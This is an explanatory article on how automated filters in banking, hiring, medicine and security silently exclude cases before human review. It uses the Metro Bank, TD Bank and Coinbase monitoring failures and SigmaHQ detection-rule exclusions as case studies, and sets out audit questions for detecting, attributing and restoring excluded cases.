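# Hidden exclusions in automated decision systems: how to detect, attribute and contest cases that never reach review

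## What a hidden exclusion is and the four questions to ask about it

Many organisations receive more cases than their staff can read. A bank handles millions of payments, a large employer may get hundreds of applications for one post, and a hospital's monitors produce more readings than its doctors can check. These organisations usually have software sort the cases first, and someone with the authority to decide then reviews what remains. Sometimes the software is a machine-learning model, which estimates something about each case from patterns in past data. Often it is simply a list of fixed rules or the data feed that carries records from one computer to another. Any step that removes cases before review is a filter, and the cases it removes are the excluded set.

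A hidden exclusion is the removal of a case, a risk or an option before review, in a way the reviewer cannot see from what remains. For example, a recruiter who opens a folder of forty applications cannot tell from the folder whether forty-five people applied or nine hundred. Most of what a decent filter removes should be removed, and reviewers could not finish the queue without filters. But when a filter removes something by mistake, reviewers have no way to notice.

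### How it differs from a refusal

An ordinary refusal produces a decision with a date, an outcome and usually a reason, which the person refused can read and appeal. In some fields the law fixes what the decision must contain. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) sets out the European rule that an online platform restricting a post must state the restriction, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated means, the legal or contractual ground and why the content falls under it, and how the user can seek redress. A hidden exclusion gives the reviewer no such record, and Brandes observes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was not recorded.

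The line is less sharp in practice, because a refusal with no usable reason is not much easier to contest than silence. Brandes looked at 25 real statements of reasons from 25 platforms and found that 18 had no free text explaining why the item fell under the rule. The figure is rough because a language model did the coding, which Brandes then checked.

An exclusion can be hidden even when the person receives a refusal. For example, an applicant may get an automatic rejection within minutes of applying, while the recruiter does not know that she applied. The definition depends on what the reviewer knows because the reviewer is the one who could have corrected the decision.

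### Five mechanisms

Items drop out before review in five main ways:

- The item never entered the system. At Metro Bank, a British lender, some transactions never reached the software that was supposed to monitor them.
- A rule removed it. A security analyst writes an exception into a detection rule to stop false alarms, and a real intrusion that fits the exception then raises no alert, a problem that *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) examines.
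- Its score fell below a threshold. A widely used model that warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening condition, failed to identify 67% of the patients who had it, according to a 2021 validation that Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite.
- It ranked too low for anyone to open it. A recruiter reads the fifty best-ranked of 800 applications and fills the post from those.
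- A summary left it out. A manager reads a one-page digest of a long inspection report, and the paragraph about a corroded valve is not on the page.

In the sepsis example, the threshold removed only the warning. The patients were still on the ward, where a nurse or doctor could notice the illness without an alert. The same model raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalised patients, which shows that a filter can let many cases through and still miss most of the cases it is meant to catch.

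The mechanisms leave different traces. A rule or a threshold acts on an item that the system already holds, so the system can log the removal if somebody has set it up to do so. A ranking removes nothing. The cutoff is wherever the recruiter stopped reading, and application number 51 is still there, one click further down. A summary leaves the original document intact for anyone who opens it. An item that never entered the system leaves no trace inside it, so the only evidence is in the records of whatever should have sent it.

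### Tucker's "algorithmic exclusion"

In *Artificial intelligence and algorithmic exclusion*, the MIT economist Catherine Tucker (2025) describes a problem similar to the item that never entered. Many systems need data about a particular person at the moment of decision. If the data are missing, the system may return no prediction about that person. Tucker calls this algorithmic exclusion, which she defines as "failure or harm arising from insufficient input data".

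She separates it from bias, and the earlier working paper in which she introduced the idea, Tucker (2023), in *Algorithmic exclusion*, does so with the standard equation of a statistical model:

Y = Xβ + ε

In the equation Y = Xβ + ε, Y is the outcome to predict, such as whether a borrower will repay. X is the information about this borrower, β is the weights the model has learned from other people, and ε is the error. Critics of biased algorithms mostly worry about β, since a model that learns from unfair history will reproduce it. Algorithmic exclusion is a gap in X. Fair weights don't fix this, because the information they would be multiplied by is missing.

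Her main example is a lender's screening system. A fairness audit compares approval rates by race or gender and finds them equal. But applicants without a credit history, a formal employment record or a stable address may never reach the stage where the algorithm decides, in which case the audit doesn't count them. A credit model that requires five years of formal income history excludes gig workers in this way, and a résumé screener that reads only structured employment records excludes people with irregular careers.

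Her evidence that this is common comes from advertising, where the stakes are lower. In a 2019 study, researchers recruited 35,000 panelists and asked fourteen data brokers, firms that compile and sell profiles of consumers, to predict the panelists' age and gender as they arrived at a website. The broker with the most predictions had them for 14,342 people, the one with the fewest had them for 346, and half of the brokers had them for fewer than 550. Part of the gap comes from the difficulty of matching browser cookies to people. Because of this and the age of the data, the numbers do not carry over to lending or hiring, but they are evidence against the assumption that somebody holds a usable file on everyone.

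Tucker wants lawmakers to name exclusion alongside bias and discrimination in bills on algorithmic fairness, and to require audits of who lacks the data a system needs. She also suggests that when a credit agency explains a score, it should tell the person which data were missing. Many American renters, for example, have no rent payments in their credit files, while homeowners' mortgage payments count toward their scores. She doesn't recommend what to do when an audit finds an exclusion.

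She also concedes that people sometimes welcome being invisible to a system. She gives immigration enforcement as an example of a system whose predictions harm the people they concern, and notes that some people deliberately avoid leaving data. Albert and Delano (2022) had already used the same term in a somewhat different sense in *Algorithmic Exclusion*, and argued more strongly that whether inclusion is desirable depends on who benefits from the technology.

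A program can detect and measure when a model does not receive an input it requires, so Tucker argues that missing data should be easy to police. Her argument holds for people whose records are incomplete. But in explaining why statistical methods for filling gaps do not solve the problem, she also writes that for many excluded people there is "no row in the dataset" at all. A program that checks only the dataset cannot find these people, so an auditor has to compare it with a list from another source, such as a register of everyone who applied.

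A missing prediction is a hidden exclusion only when it is silently treated as a rejection. If the lender passes applicants the model can't score to a loan officer, they have reached review, and they may have better prospects than applicants the model scored badly.

### Why checking the reviewed cases reveals nothing

A filter might receive 1,000 cases, 60 of which need a person's attention. It passes 100 cases to the reviewers, including 42 of the 60. Recall, the share of cases needing review that reach it, is 42 in 60, or 70%. The other 18 are among the 900 excluded cases, which the reviewers never see. The false omission rate, the share of excluded cases that needed review, is 18 in 900, or 2%.

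Suppose now that the reviewers do their job perfectly. They read all 100 cases, act on 42 and dismiss 58, and a second team rechecks every file and agrees with every decision. The quality report will be spotless. It will also contain no information about the 18, because the same report would have come out whatever the filter had thrown away:

| Cases needing review among the 1,000 | What the reviewers see | Missed | Recall | False omission rate |
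|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 42 in 100 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 60 | 42 in 100 | 18 | 70% | 2% |
| 210 | 42 in 100 | 168 | 20% | 18.7% |

The three rows look identical to the reviewers, and more diligence, more training or a third team would not help to tell them apart. Content moderation has the same structure. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* points out that an AI system selects the posts it flags as suspect, and human moderators work from that selection.

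The example also shows how much depends on which number an organisation reports. The 18 missed cases are 2% of the cases the filter discarded (the false omission rate) and 30% of the cases that mattered. A vendor selling the filter would presumably quote the 2%, which sounds negligible, but a customer might care more about the 30%. The filter is still much better than chance, since discarding 900 cases at random would be expected to lose 54 of the 60 that mattered. Overall accuracy is the least useful of these measures, because a filter that passed nothing would score 94%, while this one scores 92.4% by handling 924 of the 1,000 cases correctly (42 rightly passed and 882 rightly dropped).

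Somebody has to examine excluded cases to learn which row of the table applies. Litigators do this when they read a random sample of the documents their software discarded.

### The selective labels problem

For many filters, later events cannot show which exclusions were mistakes, because the exclusion prevents the event that would have exposed the error. Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), using bail as their example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases the defendant. Similarly, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) notes, a lender observes repayment only if it makes the loan, and an employer observes job performance only if it hires the candidate.

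*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) recounts that medical researchers have known a version of this for decades, called verification bias. To measure how accurate a diagnostic test is, researchers need to know which patients have the disease. If doctors order the definitive examination only for certain patients, the estimate of accuracy can be wrong.

The gap is one-sided because outcomes are recorded only for the cases that were accepted. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a microlender that wanted to know whether an AI system could improve on its loan officers. If an officer had granted a loan that the AI system would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. There was no such record when the officer had refused a loan that the AI system would have granted. D'Amour adds that the two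 kinds of error fall on different people. A bad loan shows up in the lender's accounts, whereas refusing someone who would have repaid mainly harms the applicant, and nobody observes it. Lenders will therefore probably work harder to reduce bad loans than wrongful refusals.

The size of the uncertainty can be calculated. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, the officers refused 100 to whom an AI system would have lent. If all 100 would have defaulted, the AI system makes 100 mistakes that the officers avoided. If all 100 would have repaid, it avoids 100 mistakes that the officers made. If both kinds of mistake count equally, the difference between the AI system's and the officers' error counts could fall anywhere in a range 200 errors wide. Collecting more data from the same officers does not narrow that range. D'Amour, commenting on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, explains that a randomised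 trial of two different human procedures can narrow it, because each procedure lets through some people whom the other would have stopped.

Retraining the filter each year on the reviewers' verdicts makes the problem worse. In the 1,000-case example, the training data would contain 42 cases that deserved review and 58 that did not. The filter can learn to drop cases like the 58, but it cannot learn to keep cases like the 18 it wrongly discarded, because none of them is in the data. If the engineers also add the 900 discarded cases, marked as not needing review, 18 of those labels will be wrong.

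Standard statistical corrections for unrepresentative samples typically give extra weight to the kinds of case that are scarce in the data. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that such corrections often fail here, even when the records contain everything that the decision-makers knew. In the extreme case, a filter removes every applicant of a certain kind, so the data contain none to give extra weight to.

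### The four questions

When someone suspects a hidden exclusion, there are four things to find out:

1. Did a filter remove something before review?
2. By what mechanism?
3. Could a control function have detected the removal?
4. Could an authorised person have put the item back before the decision took effect?

To tell whether a filter removed anything, an auditor needs the discarded items, or at least a record of them with enough detail for a person to judge each one afresh. A total such as "900 removed" shows little more than that a filter was at work. The record must also be checked against an outside source. Brandes, drawing on recent work about AI agent logs, warns that an intact log may be incomplete, and that a record written only by the party under audit cannot establish that nothing is missing. If the sending system has its own count of what it sent, the auditor can compare that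 count with the record.

The mechanism matters for attribution, which means establishing which step removed the item and who set or approved that step. The log should identify the rule, or the threshold and its value on that day, and the person who signed it off, not just record that the system rejected the item. Technical logs tend to be better at identifying the step than the person responsible for it. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, argue that records should cover the whole process, starting with commissioning, since the fault often lies in the purpose somebody chose for a model or in an assumption behind it. The record should also be made at the time of the decision, because a later reconstruction may be accurate but, as Brandes notes, a reader cannot tell it from a rationalisation.

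A control function is a person or unit that checks the system independently of those who run it, such as a compliance department, an auditor or a regulator. Showing that a control function could have detected the removal requires a test independent of the filter, meaning one that uses neither the filter's scores nor the pile it produced. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish people who correct single outputs as they appear, such as a radiologist amending an AI-generated report, from people who monitor a system's aggregate behaviour or enforce legal duties. Correcting single outputs cannot reveal a hidden exclusion, because no one sees an output to correct, so detection has to come from those who monitor aggregate behaviour or enforce legal duties.

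Counting complaints is a poor substitute for testing for hidden exclusions. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) cautions against judging an objection procedure by the number of objections, because people may not know about the procedure or may fear the consequences of using it. People whose cases were excluded without notice may not even know that there was anything to object to.

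The last question concerns restoration, which means that someone with the authority to do so returns an excluded item to review. This must happen before the point of effect, the moment a decision becomes operational. After that, only repair or compensation is possible. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) describes live operation as the critical window in which a human operator can still step in before an output takes effect. That window may last seconds for a card payment and several weeks for a job vacancy.

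Evidence of human oversight would be a named person with the authority and time to reopen cases, not just a box labelled "human oversight" on an organisation chart. Gaube and colleagues describe an illusion of control that arises when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. This applies to an employee who may flag a wrongly discarded application but cannot reopen it, and to a manager who can reopen it but has four hundred other files due the same afternoon.

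A good answer to one question doesn't guarantee a good answer to another. For example, a company that samples its discarded applications every quarter has a working test and may well find the people it wrongly excluded, but it may not find them until two months after it filled the posts.

### When nobody kept a record

Investigators will often ask for the excluded set and learn that no record of it was kept. This leaves the first two questions open, but for most purposes the answer to the other two is no. Without a record of what the filter removed, inside the system or upstream of it, a control function had nothing to test, and nobody could have restored an item they had no means of finding. Writing "unknown" against all four questions would therefore omit a finding about the organisation, one that holds whether or not any particular exclusion was a mistake.

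A missing record does not show that there were mistakes, and records can be missing for different reasons. Cobbe and colleagues describe unwitting opacity, where the people who build and run a system do not think to record the relevant parts of the process, and intentional opacity, where a company conceals details to protect its commercial interests. They also warn against recording everything, which raises privacy and surveillance concerns. An employer may have good reason to delete the applications of people it did not hire, but it could still keep a count of what each step removed, the name of whoever approved the step, and a small random sample for checking. An employer that has kept none of these cannot say how many suitable people its filter rejected, and should not claim that the number is low.

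## Metro Bank: transactions that never entered the monitoring system

On 12 November 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, fined Metro Bank £16,675,200 for failing to monitor more than 60 million transactions for signs of money laundering. Metro accepted the findings and its chief executive called the matter a legacy issue, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Fines Metro Bank $21 Million for Money Laundering Protection Lapses*. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the main source for the rest of this section, describes the system as a data feed and a set of fixed rules and does not mention machine learning.

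British banks must monitor their customers' transactions for patterns that suggest money laundering or terrorist financing. At all but the smallest banks, software checks the transactions against rules called scenarios and raises an alert when one matches. Staff then investigate the alert and, if they find the activity suspicious, send the authorities a suspicious activity report.

### How an account dropped out

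Metro switched on its automated monitoring system on 6 June 2016. When planning the system, Metro had listed real-time monitoring of all retail and commercial transactions as a "must have". For reasons that included operational resilience, it fed the system from a data store, a separate database holding a nearly live copy of the data, rather than directly from the core banking system. The data store sent batch files containing customer records (such as address and country of residence), account records (such as the account number) and transaction records.

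The monitoring system accepted an account record only if the customer was already in the system, and a transaction record only if the account was. This requirement, known as referential integrity, is sensible because software can hardly assess whether a payment is unusual for a customer it cannot identify. But it also meant that one missing record could block every record that depended on it.

When a customer opened an account and used it on the same day, the following happened:

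1. The customer record reached the monitoring system and loaded normally.
2. The logic that filled the batch file looked for account records stamped with the processing day minus one. The new account's record carried the processing day plus one, so the data store never sent it.
3. The transaction records went across as they should.
4. The monitoring system did not hold the account, so it rejected the transactions, giving as its reason that it did not know the account number.
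5. It rejected every later transaction on that account too, until an update to the account record cleared the fault.

Step 5 made a small fault much larger. The error affected about 166,000 accounts and kept over 46.5 million transactions, worth over £31.5 billion, out of monitoring. On average, what a customer did on the first day excluded roughly 280 transactions. Metro at first believed that the gap closed once an account had a day without transactions. Only after 2020 did it establish that the gap lasted until the next update.

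From June 2016 to December 2020, the system rejected at least 60,483,951 transactions out of about 1,008 million, or 6.0%. They were worth over £51 billion, or 7.6% of the total value. Metro could not say precisely how many of some 13.8 million rejections came from the timestamp error and how many from other data faults. The FCA thinks the timestamp error was probably the only material cause, because rejected transactions fell from 1,352,665 in July 2019, the month of the fix, to 438 in August.

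The monitoring system held no trace of the unsent account records, but it saved the transactions it rejected in folders, with a file explaining why. Metro therefore had a record of most of the excluded data from the start.

### Why nobody noticed for almost three years

Until July 2019, nobody at Metro checked whether the monitoring system was receiving complete data. This check, called reconciliation, compares the records sent to a system with those it accepted and rejected. Metro later told the FCA that it could not identify who had been responsible for data completeness before January 2020. Several of the people involved had left, and the bank found little documentation of who was supposed to do what.

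Metro should have noticed the problem from the rejected records. It called them "Bad Data", and had a process for correcting rejected customer records but none for rejected accounts or transactions. The IT department produced a daily list of customer records to correct but sometimes did not email it to the team responsible, so a backlog built up between September 2016 and March 2017. That team also had no access to the records of Partnerships, the part of the bank that served intermediaries such as pension providers and wealth managers. In April 2018, staff reported that 2,772 of 4,448 rejected customer records (62%) were from Partnerships. The team could correct about a third of the records it received and had no procedure for passing the rest to someone who could correct them. When it corrected a customer record, nobody made sure that the customer's accounts then loaded too.

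The folders also held many transfers within Metro, such as double entries in the general ledger, that needed no monitoring. Metro had left its internal accounts out of the feed but included their transactions, so the system rejected thousands of these transactions every day because they had no matching account. Anyone who opened the folders had to find the customers' payments among them.

As a result, no one knew how big the problem was, and the available figures could have supported very different responses. Staff estimated that 12% of transactions were going unmonitored in January 2018 and 10.8% in March, including internal transfers. A summary paper the next month gave a figure of about 26% for transactions failing to load each day. An outside compliance firm reported about 20% in March 2019. These figures cover different dates and probably measure different things, and all are well above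 the 6.0% that the FCA eventually gave for the whole period. The problem would have looked much smaller if measured by customers, since bad data left only 5,849 of about 1.2 million (0.48%) unmonitored in early 2018.

### What happened to the staff warnings

In March 2016, before the system went live, Metro's IT staff noted that bad data could be a problem and that the bank would need a process to handle it. By mid-2017, staff were raising the matter with a senior member of the bank's Financial Crime Steering Group.

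The committee discussed the concern on 18 January 2018 and agreed on a review, with results due in February. It then removed the action from the final minutes, on the grounds that there was "no context" and that nobody had yet substantiated the concern. This reasoning was circular, because the review was the means of substantiating it. The FCA points out that, without an action in the minutes, the committee had nothing to track and no reminder to ask for the missing context. The subject did not appear in the committee's papers again until after Metro had found the timestamp error in April 2019.

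Less senior staff kept trying, and a new working group commissioned the April 2018 report. The report noted that nobody compared the customers, accounts and transactions in the source systems with those in the monitoring system, so a record that failed to extract might "fail silently". It presented this as a theoretical possibility, but it had been happening to account records for almost two years. The working group planned to take the matter to senior management and expected an update in September 2018. The update never came, and the group then dropped the item from its agenda.

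A second body, the Financial Crime Operations Risk Board, ranked bad data fifth among its top risks in May 2018 and fourth in July. It asked a junior member to find out from a senior colleague who should be managing the risk. In August the junior member was about to move to the policy team, so the board agreed that the task would move with them and stopped tracking it. By September bad data had dropped out of the top five, which would have looked much the same on the board's list as if somebody had solved the problem. Metro has no formal record that the conversation with the senior colleague took place.

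The cancelled review would probably have found the error a year earlier if it had examined the rejected transactions. The most common reason recorded for rejection was an unknown account number. Anyone who traced a few of those numbers back to the data store would have found that the accounts were there but had not been sent to the monitoring system. However, the staff who raised the alarm did not know about the timestamps, so a hurried review might have stopped at Partnerships, the cause they knew best. The FCA also accepts that their reports were preliminary and meant mainly to raise awareness.

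Metro discovered the error on 17 April 2019 while testing an upgrade to its core banking system. It told the FCA on 29 May and applied a fix on 21 July.

### The daily count and what it can catch

During 2020 Metro made several one-off comparisons between the data store and the monitoring system. In March, for example, it found that 125 of 374,593 accounts had failed to load. Staff loaded the missing records by hand, but none of the comparisons covered transactions.

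From 17 December 2020 the data store sent a count file with each batch, giving the number of customer, account and transaction records. Metro could then check a simple equation:

records sent = records accepted + records rejected

If the two sides differed, the financial crime team received an email. Three days earlier, Metro had also removed internal transfers from the feed, so the rejected total was now informative.

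As an example of such a check, suppose the bank gains 500 new customers in one day, each with one new account, and 120 of them use the account immediately. The old timestamp error is still present, and a network fault also loses 50 transactions on the way to the monitoring system.

| Record type | Held in data store | Sent | Accepted | Rejected | Unaccounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 500 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
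| Accounts | 500 | 380 | 380 | 0 | 0 |
| Transactions | 100,000 | 100,000 | 99,650 | 300 | 50 |

The check finds the 50 lost transactions, because 99,650 and 300 do not add up to 100,000. It does not find the timestamp error, because the data store never sent the 120 accounts. They are missing from both sides of the equation, so the account line balances. The 300 transactions on those accounts also balance, because the system recorded them as rejected.

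Two further checks would catch the error. The first compares the number of accounts held (500) with the number sent (380). The second tracks the rejected total over time. If 120 more accounts drop out each day and each makes one transaction a day, the system will reject about 6,000 transactions a day after fifty days, or 6% of the traffic. The FCA considers that an effective reconciliation from June 2016 could have exposed the error sooner. That seems right if someone also looked at the rejected total or compared the lists of accounts, because a check that sent an email only when it found a mismatch could have run for three years without sending one.

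Counts have other blind spots:

- Forty missing records and forty duplicates cancel out. Matching record numbers instead of totals would reveal both.
- A payment of £90,000 that loads as £90 still counts as one record. A comparison of total values would show the difference.
- A record that never reached the data store is missing from the figure that everything else is measured against.
- A record can load perfectly and then meet no rule that examines it.

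Metro's later analysis showed that at least 99.7% of the transactions meant for monitoring had loaded consistently since the fix of July 2019. But for seventeen months after the fix, the bank did not know this and had no routine way to check, and the FCA counted those months as part of the breach.

### Reviewing the past

Metro could not reload a rejected transaction after its day had passed, because the software would not load a record whose date stamp was earlier than the system date. The software also had no replay function. Even if staff had corrected the account the next morning, the system would have monitored new payments but not the earlier ones.

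Metro therefore had to repeat the monitoring outside the system, in what banks call a lookback. It began in July 2019 by comparing the full list of accounts in the data store with the list in the monitoring system. Staff had pointed out fifteen months earlier that this comparison was missing. About 238,000 accounts were absent from the monitoring system. The timestamp error explained 166,358 of them, and nearly all the others had never had a transaction. Metro then applied its scenarios to the missing accounts and to other accounts held by the same customers, because some scenarios apply to a customer's behaviour as a whole.

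The lookback also had a hidden exclusion. Because of a coding error, it covered 152,225 customers instead of 212,205. This time a control function tested the list of included customers. Metro's own audit, begun in late 2020, found the error within months, and the bank generated 4,946 alerts on top of the original 10,162.

Staff reviewed the first set of alerts between April and October 2020 and the second between January and March 2022. The two reviews led to 153 suspicious activity reports and 43 notices closing customers' accounts. By then, some of the transactions were more than five years old. With Metro's batch files, an alert might have come too late to stop a first payment even when everything worked. But a prompt alert could have led the bank to stop the next payment or close the account, whereas after several years it could only report the past payments.

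The lookback led to only 153 reports, or about one for every 305,000 previously unmonitored transactions. The bank had already filed 1,403 reports about customers in the review, so the lookback added only about a tenth to that total. The FCA does not identify any laundering scheme that passed through the gap, and bases its case on the increased risk. But the 153 reports cover only activity that Metro's own scenarios flagged, years late, and not suspicious activity that those scenarios would have missed anyway.

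### TD Bank: leaving transactions out by choice

On 10 October 2024, a month before the Metro fine, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to break the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay over $1.8 billion, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). As at Metro, monitoring ran on fixed scenarios and most transactions went unexamined, but TD Bank had decided to leave them out.

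The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts* sets out what TD admitted. After about 2011 the bank did not monitor any domestic payments through the Automated Clearing House (ACH), the network that carries many American wages and bill payments. It also did not monitor most cheques or any transfers between accounts at TD. Between January 2018 and April 2024 its automated system missed 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value. These were over 14.6 billion transactions, worth more than $18.3 trillion, and included both lower-risk and higher-risk activity.

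A daily count like Metro's would not necessarily have raised an alarm at TD, because the expected total leaves out any transaction type the bank has put out of scope. The suitable check is a coverage assessment, in which staff list every type of transaction the bank handles and identify which monitoring scenarios examine each one. The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime bureau, records that TD's 2017 assessment correctly reported no active monitoring of domestic ACH payments. Later assessments wrongly reported that the system covered ACH, when it covered only the small international part, and nobody had tested which transactions the system examined. TD has neither admitted nor denied the facts in this order that go beyond its guilty plea.

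The gap became obvious in 2023, when TD compared its old monitoring system with the replacement it was preparing. One presentation to executives put the difference at $220 billion of transactions a month. FinCEN counted at least four such presentations between August 2023 and February 2024, and found that the bank began to address the risk only after a regulator had learned of the gap. Comparing two systems that should cover the same cases is a good way to find exclusions, but it helps little unless the people who see the result act on it.

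Transactions can also enter a monitoring system and still escape detection, as happened at TD with Zelle, an app for payments between individuals. In August 2020 the bank added Zelle payments to two existing scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers within five days, but Zelle customers could move no more than $10,000 in thirty days. The Department of Justice concluded that the scenarios captured activity that "effectively could not occur through Zelle". TD executives nevertheless told their regulator in 2021 that the bank was monitoring Zelle with scenarios.

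The damage at TD is better documented than at Metro. Three laundering networks moved over $670 million through TD's accounts. The omission of ACH payments and cheques from monitoring does not explain all of that, because the largest network deposited cash. The bank had switched off several scenarios for large business cash deposits in about 2011, intending to recalibrate them, but left them off until late 2022.

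### Who is responsible for an error, and who for a decision

Investigators can trace Metro's unmonitored transactions to logic that looked for the wrong date, but nobody chose to exclude them. The more serious failure was that no one checked the feed, and Metro could not name the person who should have checked it.

At TD people did choose. According to the Department of Justice, the bank raised its risk rating for domestic ACH payments to "medium" in 2012, largely because it was not monitoring them, and staff proposed scenarios to close the gap. An executive in the global anti-money-laundering group rejected the proposal. Another employee argued for monitoring in 2019 and again in 2020 and got nowhere. Managers were working under what the bank called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant that budgets should not grow from year to year. More monitoring would have meant more alerts, and more staff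 to read them. (Security teams write exceptions into their detection rules to reduce false alarms, for a similar reason.)

When a regulator identified the gap in TD's monitoring, the bank said it had historically rated ACH payments as low-risk. FinCEN found this to be incorrect, and TD later could not locate any analysis supporting the exclusion.

Leaving a type of transaction out of monitoring can be legitimate. Metro, for example, improved its monitoring when it removed internal transfers. Under American law, a bank's programme should be based on risk, which implies that the bank may examine some things more closely than others. But someone must be able to show who decided on the exclusion, on what grounds, and when the bank last reconsidered it. TD had not systematically reviewed its exclusions since 2008.

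The FCA found that Metro had failed to take reasonable care, and did not list deliberate or reckless conduct among the factors that made the breach serious. TD, by contrast, pleaded guilty to crimes. But an error can become something like a decision once people know about it. In its civil cases, FinCEN needs to show only reckless disregard or willful blindness to call a violation willful. Metro's timestamp error was an accident throughout, but leaving the rejected transactions unread after January 2018, when a senior committee had discussed them, was closer to a choice.

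Metro's staff could not have reloaded an old transaction even with full authority, whereas TD's executives could have brought ACH payments into monitoring from any date if they had been willing to pay for it.

### Similar cases in 2025 and 2026

On 6 November 2025 Ireland's central bank announced a fine of about €21.5 million for the cryptocurrency company Coinbase Europe. Faults in the company's monitoring system had left 30.4 million transactions, worth over €176 billion, without proper monitoring over twelve months. These were about 31% of its transactions in that period, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025). Coinbase said that three coding errors had stopped five of its 21 monitoring scenarios from fully screening all transactions, as reported in Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase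 Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). If so, the fault was in the scenarios, and a check comparing the number of records sent with the number loaded could have passed while the fault lasted.

Coinbase found the errors while testing its compliance systems and corrected them within two to three weeks, Banking Dive reports. Monitoring the affected transactions took almost three years to complete and produced 2,708 suspicious transaction reports, about one for every 11,000 transactions. That is some 27 times the rate in Metro's lookback. The two firms have different customers and report under different national rules, so the ratio is not a fair comparison of risk, but it is a good reason not to assume that one firm's excluded transactions will produce as few reports as another's. Coinbase points out that the reports record suspicions and do not establish that any crime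 took place.

In the largest recent case, which concerns thresholds, FinCEN imposed a $1.2 billion penalty on Bank of America on 13 October 2026, and another regulator's $750 million penalty counts towards that sum, according to IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026). The bank had known for years that potentially suspicious activity was not reaching its investigators. According to a lawyers' summary of the findings, The Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), the bank's validation reports had repeatedly found reportable activity below its thresholds. Yet when the bank recalibrated the system in 2021, it aimed to reduce the caseload and treated some loss of suspicious activity reports as permissible.

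Bank of America had been testing below its threshold, which is the right way to find out what a threshold excludes. When the bank eventually changed its settings, it identified nearly 8,900 reports it had missed, covering about $4 billion, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026). It expected the new settings to produce about 16,000 more investigations a month and require 750 more staff.

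## Security alerts: exclusions that accumulate in detection rules

Like Bank of America, computer security teams must balance the threats they miss against the alerts they have no time to read. An organisation's computers log events such as logins, file changes and program launches. Software checks these records against detection rules, much as a bank's software checks transactions against scenarios, and analysts investigate the alerts. An event that matches no rule stays in the log, where an analyst will probably never look at it. People write these rules as fixed conditions that do not adapt to data.

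Limin Yang and colleagues counted between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day in one security operations centre, according to *The Exclusion Ratchet*. Only 0.01% were true attacks, or between two and thirteen a day. In 49% of cases, the alert correctly matched the rule but the activity had a legitimate business reason, as when an administrator's software does something that intruders also do.

The person maintaining a noisy rule has few good options. Deleting the rule gives up its coverage, and lowering its severity leaves the number of alerts unchanged. A more precise rule is expensive to write and sometimes impossible, because the log record may contain nothing that separates the harmless case from the hostile one. Maintainers therefore usually add an exclusion, a condition under which the rule stays silent even though the event matches:

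alert = selection AND NOT exclusion

An exclusion is a filter, and its excluded set is every alert it prevents. The exclusion is easy to overlook because the rule still raises other alerts and appears to be working.

### One exclusion from December 2022

SigmaHQ is a public collection of detection rules, contributed by practitioners from many organisations and used by many commercial and free security products. *Important Scheduled Task Deleted/Disabled* (Bencherchali, 2022), a rule written on 5 December 2022, raises an alert when someone deletes or disables certain tasks that Windows runs automatically for its backups, its updates and its antivirus program, Defender. Attackers may remove these tasks before destroying data.

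Four days later another maintainer, Florian Roth, added an exclusion because Defender removes and re-creates its own tasks during upgrades, which was setting off the rule. Roth exempted events in which the acting account belonged to a machine rather than a person, and explained why in a comment beside the new line. The exclusion was sensible, but there is no guidance in the rule or the repository on when to reconsider it, so it would stay in place even if Defender's upgrades stopped causing false alarms.

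The exclusion was also broader than necessary, applying to all seven groups of tasks that the rule monitors although only Defender's had caused trouble. A later version, dated March 2023, limits it to deletions of Defender's tasks. Somebody evidently reviewed the exclusion, but it still has no expiry date.

### Counting nine years of changes

*The Exclusion Ratchet*, an August 2026 preprint by Sudaroli Dhananjeyan and Kumaran U, examines thousands of such decisions together, using SigmaHQ's revision history from December 2016 to April 2026. Of 4,204 rules, 2,355 had their detection logic changed at least once, with 8,234 such revisions in all.

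Nobody labels a revision as an exclusion, so the researchers wrote a fixed test that compares three counts before and after each revision:

- Ep, the number of conditions in the rule's exclusions
- Ev, the number of values listed in those conditions
- Sp, the number of conditions in the selection, ignoring any that match everything

A revision counts as narrowing if ΔSp ≤ 0 and either ΔEp > 0, or ΔEp = 0 and ΔEv > 0. For example, if a maintainer adds a fourth program to a list of three exempt programs, Sp and Ep stay the same and Ev rises by one, so the revision counts. If the maintainer extends the rule to a new kind of event and adds an exclusion to limit the alerts from the new part, Sp also rises, so the revision does not count.

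| What happened to the exclusions | Revisions |
|---|---|
| Added, without new coverage | 1,642 |
| Withdrawn | 304 |
| Rewritten, with no net change | 354 |
| Added along with new coverage | 73 |
| Nothing | 5,861 |

Maintainers added exclusions 5.4 times for every time they withdrew one. Exclusions accumulated across many rules, not just a few noisy ones. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions ever changed, 481 ended up with more than they started with and 37 with fewer. The average rule also went from under 0.1 net exclusions in the early years to about 0.57 by 2026, so growth in the number of rules does not explain the increase.

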